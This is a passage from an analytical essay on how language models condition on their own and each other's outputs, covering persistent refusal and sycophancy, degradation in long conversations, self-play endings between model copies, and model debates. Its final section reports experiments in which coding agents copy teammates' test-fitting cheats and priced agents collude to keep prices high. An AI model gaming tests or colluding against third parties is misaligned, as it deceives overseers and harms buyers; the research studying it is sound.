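Setting p equal to its next value in the equation above gives p = 0.77, and every conversation approaches this refusal rate whatever its first answer was. The chain therefore has no trap, although Simhi and colleagues describe the models as "geometrically trapped" by their history.

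Refusals do come in long runs, however. The model has a 10% chance of ending a run at each turn, so the average run lasts ten turns. It would last about four if the model refused each request independently 77% of the time. In a 20-turn conversation, a run of ten could easily look like a trap.

The chain can't settle the matter, because it assumes that only the last answer affects the next one. If each repetition strengthened the behaviour enough, the chance of leaving it could shrink towards zero, and some conversations would never leave it. Simhi and colleagues tested whether earlier answers also have an effect, using higher-order chains, which take several past answers into account. They compared the chance of a behaviour after k answers in a row that showed it with its chance when the earliest of those k answers didn't. The difference was largest for k = 1 and much smaller, though still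 positive, for k = 2 and 3.

A long run predicts the next answer better than a single occurrence does, and an influence of 3% after three turns is probably too low. But the extra effect of each earlier answer shrinks quickly, whereas in a trap the chance of leaving would keep falling, so "sticky" would be a better word than "trap".

Kaplanski's text loops also suggest that repetition has diminishing effects. In the loop that kept its whole history, large injections that repeated one passage left 54–58% of runs outside their original cluster, compared with 74–79% for varied text of the same size. This fits the discount for later examples in the belief-accumulation formula.

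A more serious problem is that Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions by similarity. A model will probably refuse two neighbouring requests for help with a weapon even if the first refusal doesn't influence the second. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the average trace fell to 1.06. They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic, but shuffling also separates questions the model would have answered similarly anyway.

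A further test helps to distinguish these explanations. Using Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller pool of questions, they compared answers to the same question when the preceding answer had or had not shown the behaviour. Adding the two chances of staying in the same state and subtracting 1, as before, gives the last column of this table:

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different preceding answer (Llama only) |
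|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a correct answer | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The last column averages 0.10, about a third of the original 0.31, and the drop is steepest for refusal. The comparison is rough, because the first two columns average three models and the last covers one, but it suggests that much of the apparent persistence of refusal came from the order of the questions. More of the effect remained for sycophancy. An influence of 0.10 would fall to 1% after two turns. A cleaner test would edit the preceding answer and leave everything else unchanged, as Sinha and colleagues did with the totals.

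"Geometrically" refers to the models' activations. Simhi and colleagues recorded the activations at the first token of each answer, averaged them separately for answers with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles tended to go with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). The 18 points cluster by behaviour, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent cases would be.

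Shuffling the questions left the angles almost unchanged, even though the traces fell towards 1. A wide angle therefore can't be enough to keep a model repeating a behaviour. It may only mean that the model represents refusing and complying very differently, which would help detect a refusal but would not explain why another follows.

### A collapse with several possible causes

Some conversations deteriorate far more than these figures suggest. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports two experiments, and the smaller one gives a better estimate of how a model's own replies affect it. Three models received 48 maths problems in pieces, over four to nine turns. In one condition the context contained the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and in the other only the user's messages.

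Without its own replies in the context, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems instead of 69%, and Mistral-7B solved 35% instead of 6%. Llama-4 Scout improved from 85% to 96%, a difference that could be due to chance. With its replies in the context, Mistral often still asked for more information at the last turn, when it already had every piece. The problem had been incomplete for several turns, and the model kept treating it as incomplete after that was no longer true. Removing the replies also shortens the context, so Şenol attributes the improvement to the whole change and not only to removing the replies' content.

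The larger experiment used 100-turn conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B kept track of a budget, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones. At each turn the user reported events, such as a delivery of 40 crates to warehouse B, and asked a question about the current state. A program calculated the correct answers. Şenol calibrated the difficulty for each model, then ran 30 conversations with each.

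With the full transcript in the context, accuracy was about 0.6 over the first five turns, between 0.25 and 0.31 over turns 6 to 20, and about 0.1 after that. Harder questions did not cause the decline, because accuracy after turn 20 was only 0.10 to 0.14 even in conversations whose questions stayed easy throughout. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, which the program supplied, accuracy in the easy conversations was 0.82 to 0.86.

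Self-conditioning may account for only part of this gap. The summary removes the model's old replies, but it also shortens the context and does the bookkeeping, and Şenol acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these effects. The bookkeeping could matter a great deal. In the running-total task, the last answer contains the total, so the model has only one number to add. Şenol's questions vary from turn to turn, and a model may have to reconstruct a warehouse's stock from dozens of earlier events, which would be hard even if every previous reply were correct.

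Two more conditions would help, one that keeps all the user's messages but removes the replies, and one that replaces the replies with correct ones. Comparing the correct replies with the model's own would isolate the effect of its mistakes.

The failures were also hard to notice from the answers alone. Şenol had GPT-4o-mini answer each turn several times from the same context. Between the first five turns and the last twenty, its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but the rate of agreement among its answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, and their wording became slightly more alike. The model was often consistently wrong, which is a little like the certainty of a delusion. But no one challenged its answers, so this is not evidence that it would have resisted correction.

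Models seem to need less history for ordinary conversations than for a stock ledger. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer later user messages from real chatbot conversations, using different versions of the history. According to GPT-5, which judged the answers, replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. Removing the whole history, including the user's earlier messages, made the answers much worse.

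In one example, a user who had received code for plotting data with one method asked for a different method. With the old reply in its context, the model copied a setting that was wrong for the new method, but it wrote correct code when that reply was left out. The old replies in the main test came from the recorded conversations, not from the models being tested, so a model can pick up patterns from text it did not write.

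Summaries may be less effective when the model has already accepted something false, because a summary by the same model could keep the false claim and omit the details that contradict it. Şenol's summaries avoided this problem because a separate program calculated them, which is possible for a ledger but not for most conversations.

### Loops without a transcript

A model can also settle into a pattern when its context contains only its latest output. Wang and colleagues found that models repeatedly paraphrasing text fell into two-step cycles. They scored how closely each version resembled the one two steps earlier, with 1 meaning identical. On English sentences, for example, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, while a single direct paraphrase would score about 0.32 against its original.

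These cycles also withstood small disturbances. When Wang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in 5% of the text after every round, the score fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words lowered it to 0.62. This comes closer to testing for an attractor than most experiments do, but the score measures only whether the alternation continued, not whether the text returned to the same two versions.

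The proposed explanation for the cycle is that paraphrasing is reversible. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true, so a model that strongly prefers one paraphrase at each step can go back and forth between the two. Repeated translation between two languages produced similar cycles. When the model also saw the previous version and had to write something different from both that and the current one, the cycle grew from two steps to three.

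The same pattern can appear when models repeatedly alter a computer program. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), the results tended to return to a small set of programs, and one chain of 300 steps mostly alternated between two.

Changing the instruction can also remove the attractor. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a sentence about music connecting people and fed its output back to it 50 times. When the instruction was to make the sentence more fluent and preserve its meaning, the text settled into a narrow range of meanings after about 20 steps. When the instruction was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way", successive versions had little in common and no stable group formed.

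Repeated negation did not alternate between a claim and its opposite, because an abstract negation discards details that the next step can't restore. Tacheny also reports no alternation in the fluency loop. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured wording, whereas Tacheny measured meaning. Alternation between two phrasings of one idea would count as a cycle in their experiment and as a single resting point in his. Tacheny's experiment used one model and one starting sentence, so it can't establish how often either pattern occurs, but it suggests that an attractor can depend on the instruction as well as on the model.

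## Where conversations between two copies of a model end up

In Anthropic's experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with almost no instruction, so the direction of the conversation had to come from the model, the wording of the opening prompt or the chat format. Later experiments varied all three, though rarely one at a time.

### From greetings to silence

Anthropic described the experiment in the model's system card, the document in which an AI company reports how it tested a model. The conversations opened with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length before moving to spiritual or poetic language. In one transcript that Anthropic calls representative, the copies start with polite questions about being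 an AI, later describe their exchange as "consciousness celebrating its own inexhaustible creativity", and finally trade folded-hands emoji and the bracketed word "Silence".

A researcher who set up such experiments recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that all the conversations took a very similar path, though they differed in flavour and in exactly where they ended. Word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns support this. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, on average 96 times, and "eternal" in all but one. Emoji use varied much more. A spiral emoji appeared in only 33 transcripts, and one transcript contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals in the set.

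Anthropic reports that over 90% of the conversations turned to consciousness, but says only that "most" reached the spiritual ending. Later accounts, including Ko and Geiping's, often apply the 90% figure to the whole progression.

When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they typically said goodbye before reaching the well-known ending of spiritual language, emoji or silence. That ending therefore seems to occur only when the conversation continues past the point where both copies would have ended it.

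Claude also reached this state from very different starting points in automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where it had a specific task or role. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one interaction, Claude began by planning a criminal network with cryptocurrency laundering and dead drops, and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." These tests are better evidence of convergence than the open-ended conversations, which all began in much the same way. But the convergence is limited, since most of the test interactions did not reach this state within 50 turns.

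### Later versions of Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from the same kind of test on several generations of Claude, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Each conversation opened with a variation on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The most common topic was whether the exchange was a performance for Opus 4.6 (46%), the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (50%), and the model's uncertainty about its own experience for Mythos Preview (50%).

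The "spiritual bliss" ending appeared in 32% of conversations for Claude Opus 4.1 and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ended 57% and 66% of their conversations by exchanging single emoji. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures, because Anthropic had previously counted any conversation that touched on consciousness, but this time assigned each conversation one dominant topic and one ending.

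Conversations between two copies of Mythos Preview most often ended, 55% of the time, in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. In one example, the two copies wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised to let the next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it and promised the same, and the next message was a turtle symbol.

So the conversations lost direction with every version of Claude, but only some versions produced spiritual content. Some conversations began with a small invented task, but Anthropic reports that the task faded within a few turns, after which the copies either tried to leave or began repeating themselves in loops. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the models differ in personality or only in trained habits of style.

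It is hard to tell from published documents whether the newest models still do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has no section on such conversations, and neither do the cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The company may have continued the test without publishing the results.

### Models from other companies

In early 2026, researchers ran a similar test on models from many companies, using 30 turns and five opening prompts, and also found that the endings differed by model. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and protocols. When the opening prompt told them to talk about climbing, they did so for a while and then began discussing it as an engineering problem. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into strings of invented compound words, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 moved toward a natural stopping point.

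The test also covered OLMo, an open model whose intermediate training versions are public. Early in its fine-tuning on example conversations, copies repeated single tokens or safety boilerplate. Later in the same stage, they exchanged identical paragraphs. Conversations became more varied after the next stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others. After long reinforcement learning, four of five runs ended in calm, Zen-like language. Only the weights differed between these versions, so training must have changed the ending, though not necessarily by rewarding it directly.

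Readers raised several objections to the set-up. All five prompts had a relaxed, permissive tone ("Go wherever feels right"), which might itself invite spiritual or self-absorbed talk, and nobody had tried a dry, clinical prompt. In some transcripts the models wrote from the start as if they were two AIs, although the stated system prompt described each only as a helpful assistant. In another, Claude wrote that it had been a human all along. That message began with a marker that may open the user's turn in Claude's chat format, so the model may have been writing the user's turn instead of its own. With only five conversations per model, one such error could be mistaken for a pattern.

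A related project looked for attractors in DeepSeek V3 without self-play. It gave the model 1,000 long conversations, asked after each one which part of the model felt "most alive", and sorted the answers into five clusters. The text of a conversation predicted its cluster moderately well. Different inputs therefore left the model in different states, which is nearly the opposite of convergence. The clusters may also depend on the question, and a more neutral question might have produced different ones.

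### What twenty debates add

In the open-ended tests, someone had to read the transcripts or choose categories for them. Ko and Geiping measured the text directly. They also paired different models, so they could test whether one model's habits could displace another's.

The prompt placed the models in a "vibrant online discussion forum". One speaker received an argument for a proposal and the other an argument against it, on topics from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. In self-play, where both speakers were copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.5 debated for 10 turns instead of 20 because of its cost. Each conversation's endpoint was the vector of 384 numbers that represented its last reply.

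The basin separation score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints around their centre. It ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron 3 Nano to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two identical clouds of points would score 2, so the lower scores are not impressive. The appendix gives a more informative ratio, which divides the other model's average distance from the first model's centre by the average distance of the first model's own endpoints. This ratio was below one for Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5, which means that Gemini's endpoints were, on average, closer to each model's centre than the model's own endpoints were.

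The models can still be distinguishable, because a tight cluster can sit near the middle of a wide one. When Ko and Geiping reduced the data to two dimensions, endpoints grouped by model rather than by topic, but only weakly (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). The broad pattern also held under a second method of converting text into numbers, as it had with neutral roles and repeated seeds. But an attractor should also bring different starts closer together. From the first turn to the last, the spread across topics shrank for only three models (Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5) and grew for the other five, by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Opus, so "region" describes the pattern better than "basin".

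### Who pulls whom

For debates between different models, picture a line from model A's self-play endpoint, at 0, to model B's, at 1. The partnerward pull on A is the position on this line that A reaches when it debates B. A pull of 0 means that B made no difference along the line, and a pull of 1 means that A went all the way to B's usual place. Ko and Geiping interpret a high pull as a sign that a model is malleable:

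| Model | Spread of self-play endpoints | Average partnerward pull |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.54 |

These numbers would be well above zero even if the models had no influence on each other. If all the endpoints were random draws from a single cloud in a space with hundreds of dimensions, any three of them would be about equally far apart and form a nearly equilateral triangle. The third point would be level with the midpoint of the line between the other two, which gives a pull of 0.5, and its distance from the line would be about 0.87 times the line's length. Grok's figures were 0.52 and 0.89, and Gemini's were 0.54 and 0.87.

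Chance also makes a model with widely scattered endpoints look malleable. Its self-play endpoint on a given topic is likely to be unusual, so a new debate will probably end somewhere more typical. For five of the seven models in the table, pull falls as spread rises. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano, the most "malleable" model, comes from a single pairing, with GPT-4o mini.

Haiku and Gemini are the exceptions, and the best evidence of real influence. Haiku's endpoints were about four times as spread out as Gemini's, so chance alone would make Haiku look like the one that moved. But when the two debated, Gemini's pull towards Haiku was 0.48 higher than Haiku's pull towards Gemini. Haiku had the advantage over all five of its partners, although the difference against Qwen was small enough to be noise. Gemini's endpoints were the most tightly clustered of any model's, yet it moved away from them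 easily. A model can therefore end up in the same place consistently when it talks to itself and still be moved easily by a different partner.

Ko and Geiping also report that different models ended 23.6% closer together after debating each other than they did in self-play, averaged over 17 pairs. The figure ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok and Gemini. Some of this closeness probably comes from shared subject matter, because the last two messages of one debate are part of the same exchange, whereas the self-play endpoints come from separate debates that may have moved to different parts of the topic.

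The clearest evidence that the models influenced each other comes from what they wrote. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated each turn for several traits. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for Qwen, the next highest), and its partners did so more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite instead made their partners more flattering. Anthropic found the same habit in Haiku with a quite different prompt, as half of Haiku's open-ended conversations were mainly about the conversation itself.

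### Agreement grows, but opinions don't harden

Most of the debates became friendlier, even though the prompts had assigned opposing views. Between the opening turns and the last three, the agreement rating rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and the positive-tone rating rose from 0.16 to 0.48. Hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10, and outright rebuttals fell from 16% of the argumentative content to 6%.

Ko and Geiping tested whether two copies of a model push each other towards extreme opinions when each keeps confirming what the other says. After every turn, with the whole debate still in its context, each model rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When the copies had neutral roles, each model settled at its own level. Grok stayed on the supportive side, Haiku stayed below the midpoint, and neither simply moved further in the direction it had started.

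In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned. Some GPT speakers who began as opponents became supporters, while Grok held to its assigned support throughout. The models reported their own views, so these results may partly reflect a tendency to sound consistent with the transcript. That tendency would make it easier to find views hardening, but Ko and Geiping did not find that they generally did.

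As these conversations go on, the two copies hedge less and agree more, but their stated opinions often become milder. Their growing certainty therefore seems to be mostly in their tone. They differ in this way from a person whose delusion becomes more elaborate and more firmly held.

### Would a conversation come back?

None of these studies tests whether a settled conversation between two copies returns to the same place after being pushed away from it. Debating a different model does push a model out of its usual region, but the other model stays until the end, so the debate can't show whether the first would return without it.

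In the closest attempt, the researchers wrote a system prompt telling copies of GPT-5.2 to avoid their habit of designing systems. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 it contained a full branching decision procedure. Because the instruction was there from the start, this was not a return to a state the conversation had already settled into. An instruction that lists forbidden subjects also puts those subjects into the context.

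An experiment with Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 could test whether spiritual language between two copies comes from the model's own tendencies or from self-conditioning on the earlier text. Once the copies had reached the spiritual stage, the experimenter would replace one of them for five turns with a different model prompted to request help with a tax return, then bring back the original partner. In half of the runs, the experimenter would also delete the earlier spiritual turns from the context. If the spiritual language returned even without those turns, the model's own tendencies would be the likelier explanation, while a return only when the turns were kept would point to self-conditioning.

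### Why they end where they do

Any explanation has to cover both the common loss of direction and the very different forms it takes, and these may have separate causes.

One proposal, which Ko and Geiping attribute to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that the conversation amplifies a small bias. Each copy reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly, and the effect compounds. If every reply were 15% more "spiritual" than the message before it, the messages would be 2.7 times as spiritual after seven turns and 66 times after thirty. That would explain why copies of Claude Opus 4 that left after seven turns had barely begun to become spiritual. The proposal also fits the steady rise in agreement and positive tone. It fits the questionnaire results less well, so the amplification would have to apply to some traits, such as warmth, but not to all of them.

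*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* suggests four other properties that might increase with every turn: simplicity, talk about the conversation itself, confidence, and how hard the statements are to contradict. "Everything is one" ranks high on most of them. Hedging and rebuttal decreased over time in Ko and Geiping's debates. But a general tendency of conversations can't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 designs protocols or why newer Claude models stopped talking about cosmic unity.

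The amplification account can be tested with single replies. An experimenter could write messages that range from slightly to extremely spiritual, give each to a fresh copy of the model, and rate how spiritual the replies are. If the account is right, replies to mildly spiritual messages should be more spiritual than the messages, and making a message slightly more spiritual should increase the reply's rating by more than the message's. The level at which replies stop being more spiritual than the messages should then predict where long conversations settle.

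Another explanation is that training never fully defines the assistant character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data, as the blogger nostalgebraist argues in an essay that Ko and Geiping summarise. With no human to assist, the character would then drift towards whatever training reinforced most. This fits the differences between models well, because each company trains its assistant differently. The changes across OLMo's training stages also support it.

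If that is right, giving the copies fuller characters should change how the conversation ends, even if everything else stays the same. Two copies playing, say, a retired plumber and her brother, with detailed biographies and the same freedom to talk about anything, should not end up writing in Sanskrit. The intensity of their replies should also stay near what suits the characters, however intense the messages they receive. Under amplification, the intensity of the replies would instead rise with that of the messages and exceed it. Researchers could also use the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to its assistant character, to check whether the copies leave that character before the spiritual language begins.

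A simpler possibility is that the copies run out of things to say. They have the same knowledge and nobody adds new information, so after exchanging their opening thoughts they can only comment on the exchange and say goodbye. Anthropic reports a similar case in which the user contributes almost nothing, sending only "hi" over and over. Mythos Preview was confused for about seven turns. It then invented serial stories, including one about eleven animals on a quest against a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter", and developed them over 50 to 100 turns. After that, its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi".

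The final shrinking supports the idea and means the partner need not be a copy. But Mythos Preview kept producing entertaining replies to "hi" for much longer than it did in many conversations with itself, so a lack of new information can't determine how quickly a conversation decays. It may matter that the copies kept exchanging thanks and farewells, which invite more of the same.

If conversations become rituals because they run out of novelty, a new fact or puzzle every few turns should keep them going in every model, and a different partner with nothing new to say should not. The automated tests of Claude Opus 4 suggest that outside input helps but isn't always enough, because Claude had a task in all of them and still reached the spiritual state in 13%. Loss of novelty could explain why a conversation becomes a ritual, but it doesn't explain which ritual it becomes.

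The set-up may also be responsible. A chat model has to reply to every message, so once two copies have said they are finished, they can only say it again. Mythos Preview's circular goodbyes look like a direct result, and so does the difference it made to give Claude Opus 4 an exit. The prompts could matter too, but they can't fully explain the endings, because the same five prompts led to different endings in different models.

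This explanation would be easy to test. Endings that depend on the prompt should disappear with a clinical opening, and endings that depend on the forced reply should disappear if the models can send nothing. To test the chat format, one could ask a single copy to write the whole dialogue as a script in one long reply. If the script still ended in cosmic unity, the alternation between user and assistant turns would not be the cause. This change would not remove amplification, since the model would still be reading its own text.

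The remaining explanation is that Claude liked these states. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, it described the states as positive and joyous, if it had experiences at all. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* includes preference among its three explanations, alongside conversational dynamics and the model's limitations, but a commenter on the same page doubts that Claude has much insight into its own workings. Claude would probably describe many other states as joyous too. In a separate test of its preferences, writing a guide to a cheap water filter was one of its highest-rated tasks, but its free conversations did not turn into such guides.

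If copies of a model preferred the spiritual state, we would expect them to stay in the conversation until they reached it, even when they could leave. When copies of Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation, they typically did so before any spiritual language began. This counts against the idea that they were steering towards that state, unless they could not foresee where the conversation was heading.

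## Collusion and copied misconduct among copies of a model

Copies of Claude have led each other into trading emoji, which harmed no one. But copies that run shops or write code together can settle on something harmful, such as high prices or a way to cheat a test. Here, collusion means coordination that benefits the participants while breaking a rule or harming a third party. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, use a narrower definition that also requires secrecy.

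Collusion and copied misconduct can have three causes, which look alike from outside. The agents may each have an incentive to behave this way, as when two sellers both earn more while prices stay high. Identical models may make the same choice independently, as two copies given the same prompt often will. Or one agent's messages or actions may change what another treats as normal. Only this last cause, influence, works through the context like self-conditioning, but with another agent's words in place of the model's own.

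Four changes to an experiment help to tell the causes apart. This is what each cause would predict if it acted alone:

| Change | Shared payoff | Same choice | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the partner with a different model | Coordination continues | Coordination weakens | Continues if the new partner sends similar messages |
| Hide the partner's messages and actions | Weakens, since nobody can see or punish a betrayal | Continues | Stops |
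| Remove the gain from coordinating | Stops | Continues, perhaps on another choice | Continues |
| Start again from a clean context | Returns once the agents have relearned the payoffs | Returns at once | Stops |

Replacing the partner with a different model is a weaker test than it seems, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between two copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. N forecasters with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to only about 2.2. A script that follows a fixed rule is a cleaner replacement.

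Copies can also coordinate without communicating. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a score for how similar the other player was, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. In their written reasoning, they mostly justified cooperation as self-interested, since a similar player would probably make the same choice. Because the players exchanged no messages, hiding messages would not prevent this kind of coordination.

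### A cheat in the shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on influence, from 17 preregistered experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

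Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. This comparison alone doesn't prove that agents copied their teammates, because if the model is more likely to cheat on some problems than others, teammates will tend to cheat on the same ones independently.

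Vaid therefore planted records and varied their content. When the record contained no cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 17% and GPT-4.1 9%. Adding a single accepted cheat raised Luna's rate to 96%, Terra's to 58% and GPT-4.1's to 86%. Each model worked on the same problems with and without the cheat, so the record must have caused the increase. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

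Luna cheated 44% of the time even with no cheat to copy, apparently because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents that received this sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the sentence was missing. The sentence also explains why a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when they had no teammate's work to read and many copies made the same choice after reading the same sentence.

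### Permission or demonstration

An accepted cheat shows working code for a test that honest code can't pass, and it also suggests that the team tolerates cheating. Changing only the label on the same cheat partly separates these two kinds of information. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Rejecting a cheat helps, but it leaves the demonstration in the context. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

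The label could also matter because it shows that cheating is rewarded. A note saying that the test was known to be faulty helps check this explanation, because the cheat still counted as accepted. With the note, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna. An agent interested only in acceptance would have had no reason to copy less, so for at least two of the models, the record seems to have affected what they treated as legitimate.

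Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been recorded as accepted. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one recorded as accepted.

All 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 still cheated when it presented the same cheat as their own earlier attempt. Most of the apparent social influence may therefore come simply from having an accepted cheat in the context, whoever wrote it.

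The cheating also carried over to new tasks. Agents first solved one problem after seeing either a teammate's accepted cheat or an empty record, then solved a different problem with an empty record. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A mostly clean context removed most of the difference, as expected if the context was influencing the agents. But most agents that saw the cheat presumably cheated too, so the carryover could come from the teammate's code or from their own. An experiment could separate the two by replacing the agent's own first answer with an honest one and leaving the teammate's cheat in place.

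### From one neighbour to the next

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.

The planted cheaters may have caused less of the cheating than these figures suggest. On the first of two problems, in networks whose honest agents stayed silent, 11% of agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. The 11% is about 84 of 764 agents, but the four planted cheaters in those networks had only 24 neighbours between them, so most of the early cheats can't have been copies. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those with an empty record did. This suggests that the context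 can also lead agents to cheat by showing them failures, without a cheat to imitate. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a visible cheat does not always spread.

Agents can influence each other even when their weights differ. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models in ways that elicited cheating and found that agents built on them induced stronger closed models to cheat. It is uncertain how much this matters outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident in which agents shared exploits on a message board, but notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

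### Sellers that keep prices high

In the cheating experiments, an agent gained nothing when a teammate cheated, but competing sellers gain when a rival keeps its price high. A shared payoff is therefore the natural first explanation for high prices.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two model-run sellers set prices repeatedly. Each seller received past prices and its own sales, with instructions to maximise long-term profit. The sellers could not exchange messages, and nobody told them the rival was a machine. They still quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, meaning the prices at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own.

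Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed the sellers one feature at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten runs per condition. A "patient" seller was told to value future profits almost as much as present ones, and a "myopic" seller to value only the present round:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
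| Two myopic copies | about 0% |
| One patient copy and one myopic copy | 10% |
| Two patient copies, one unable to see its rival's prices | 7% |
| A patient copy and a patient 14-billion-parameter model | 21% |
| A patient copy and a simple trial-and-error learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |

Two myopic copies of the same model priced competitively and two models of different sizes did not, so using the same model is neither sufficient nor necessary for collusion here. In one typical run, the patient copies opened at $5.00 and $1.80 and took about 75 rounds to converge near $1.79, so they were not simply picking the same number. The goal in the prompt had the largest effect, which is good evidence for the payoff explanation.

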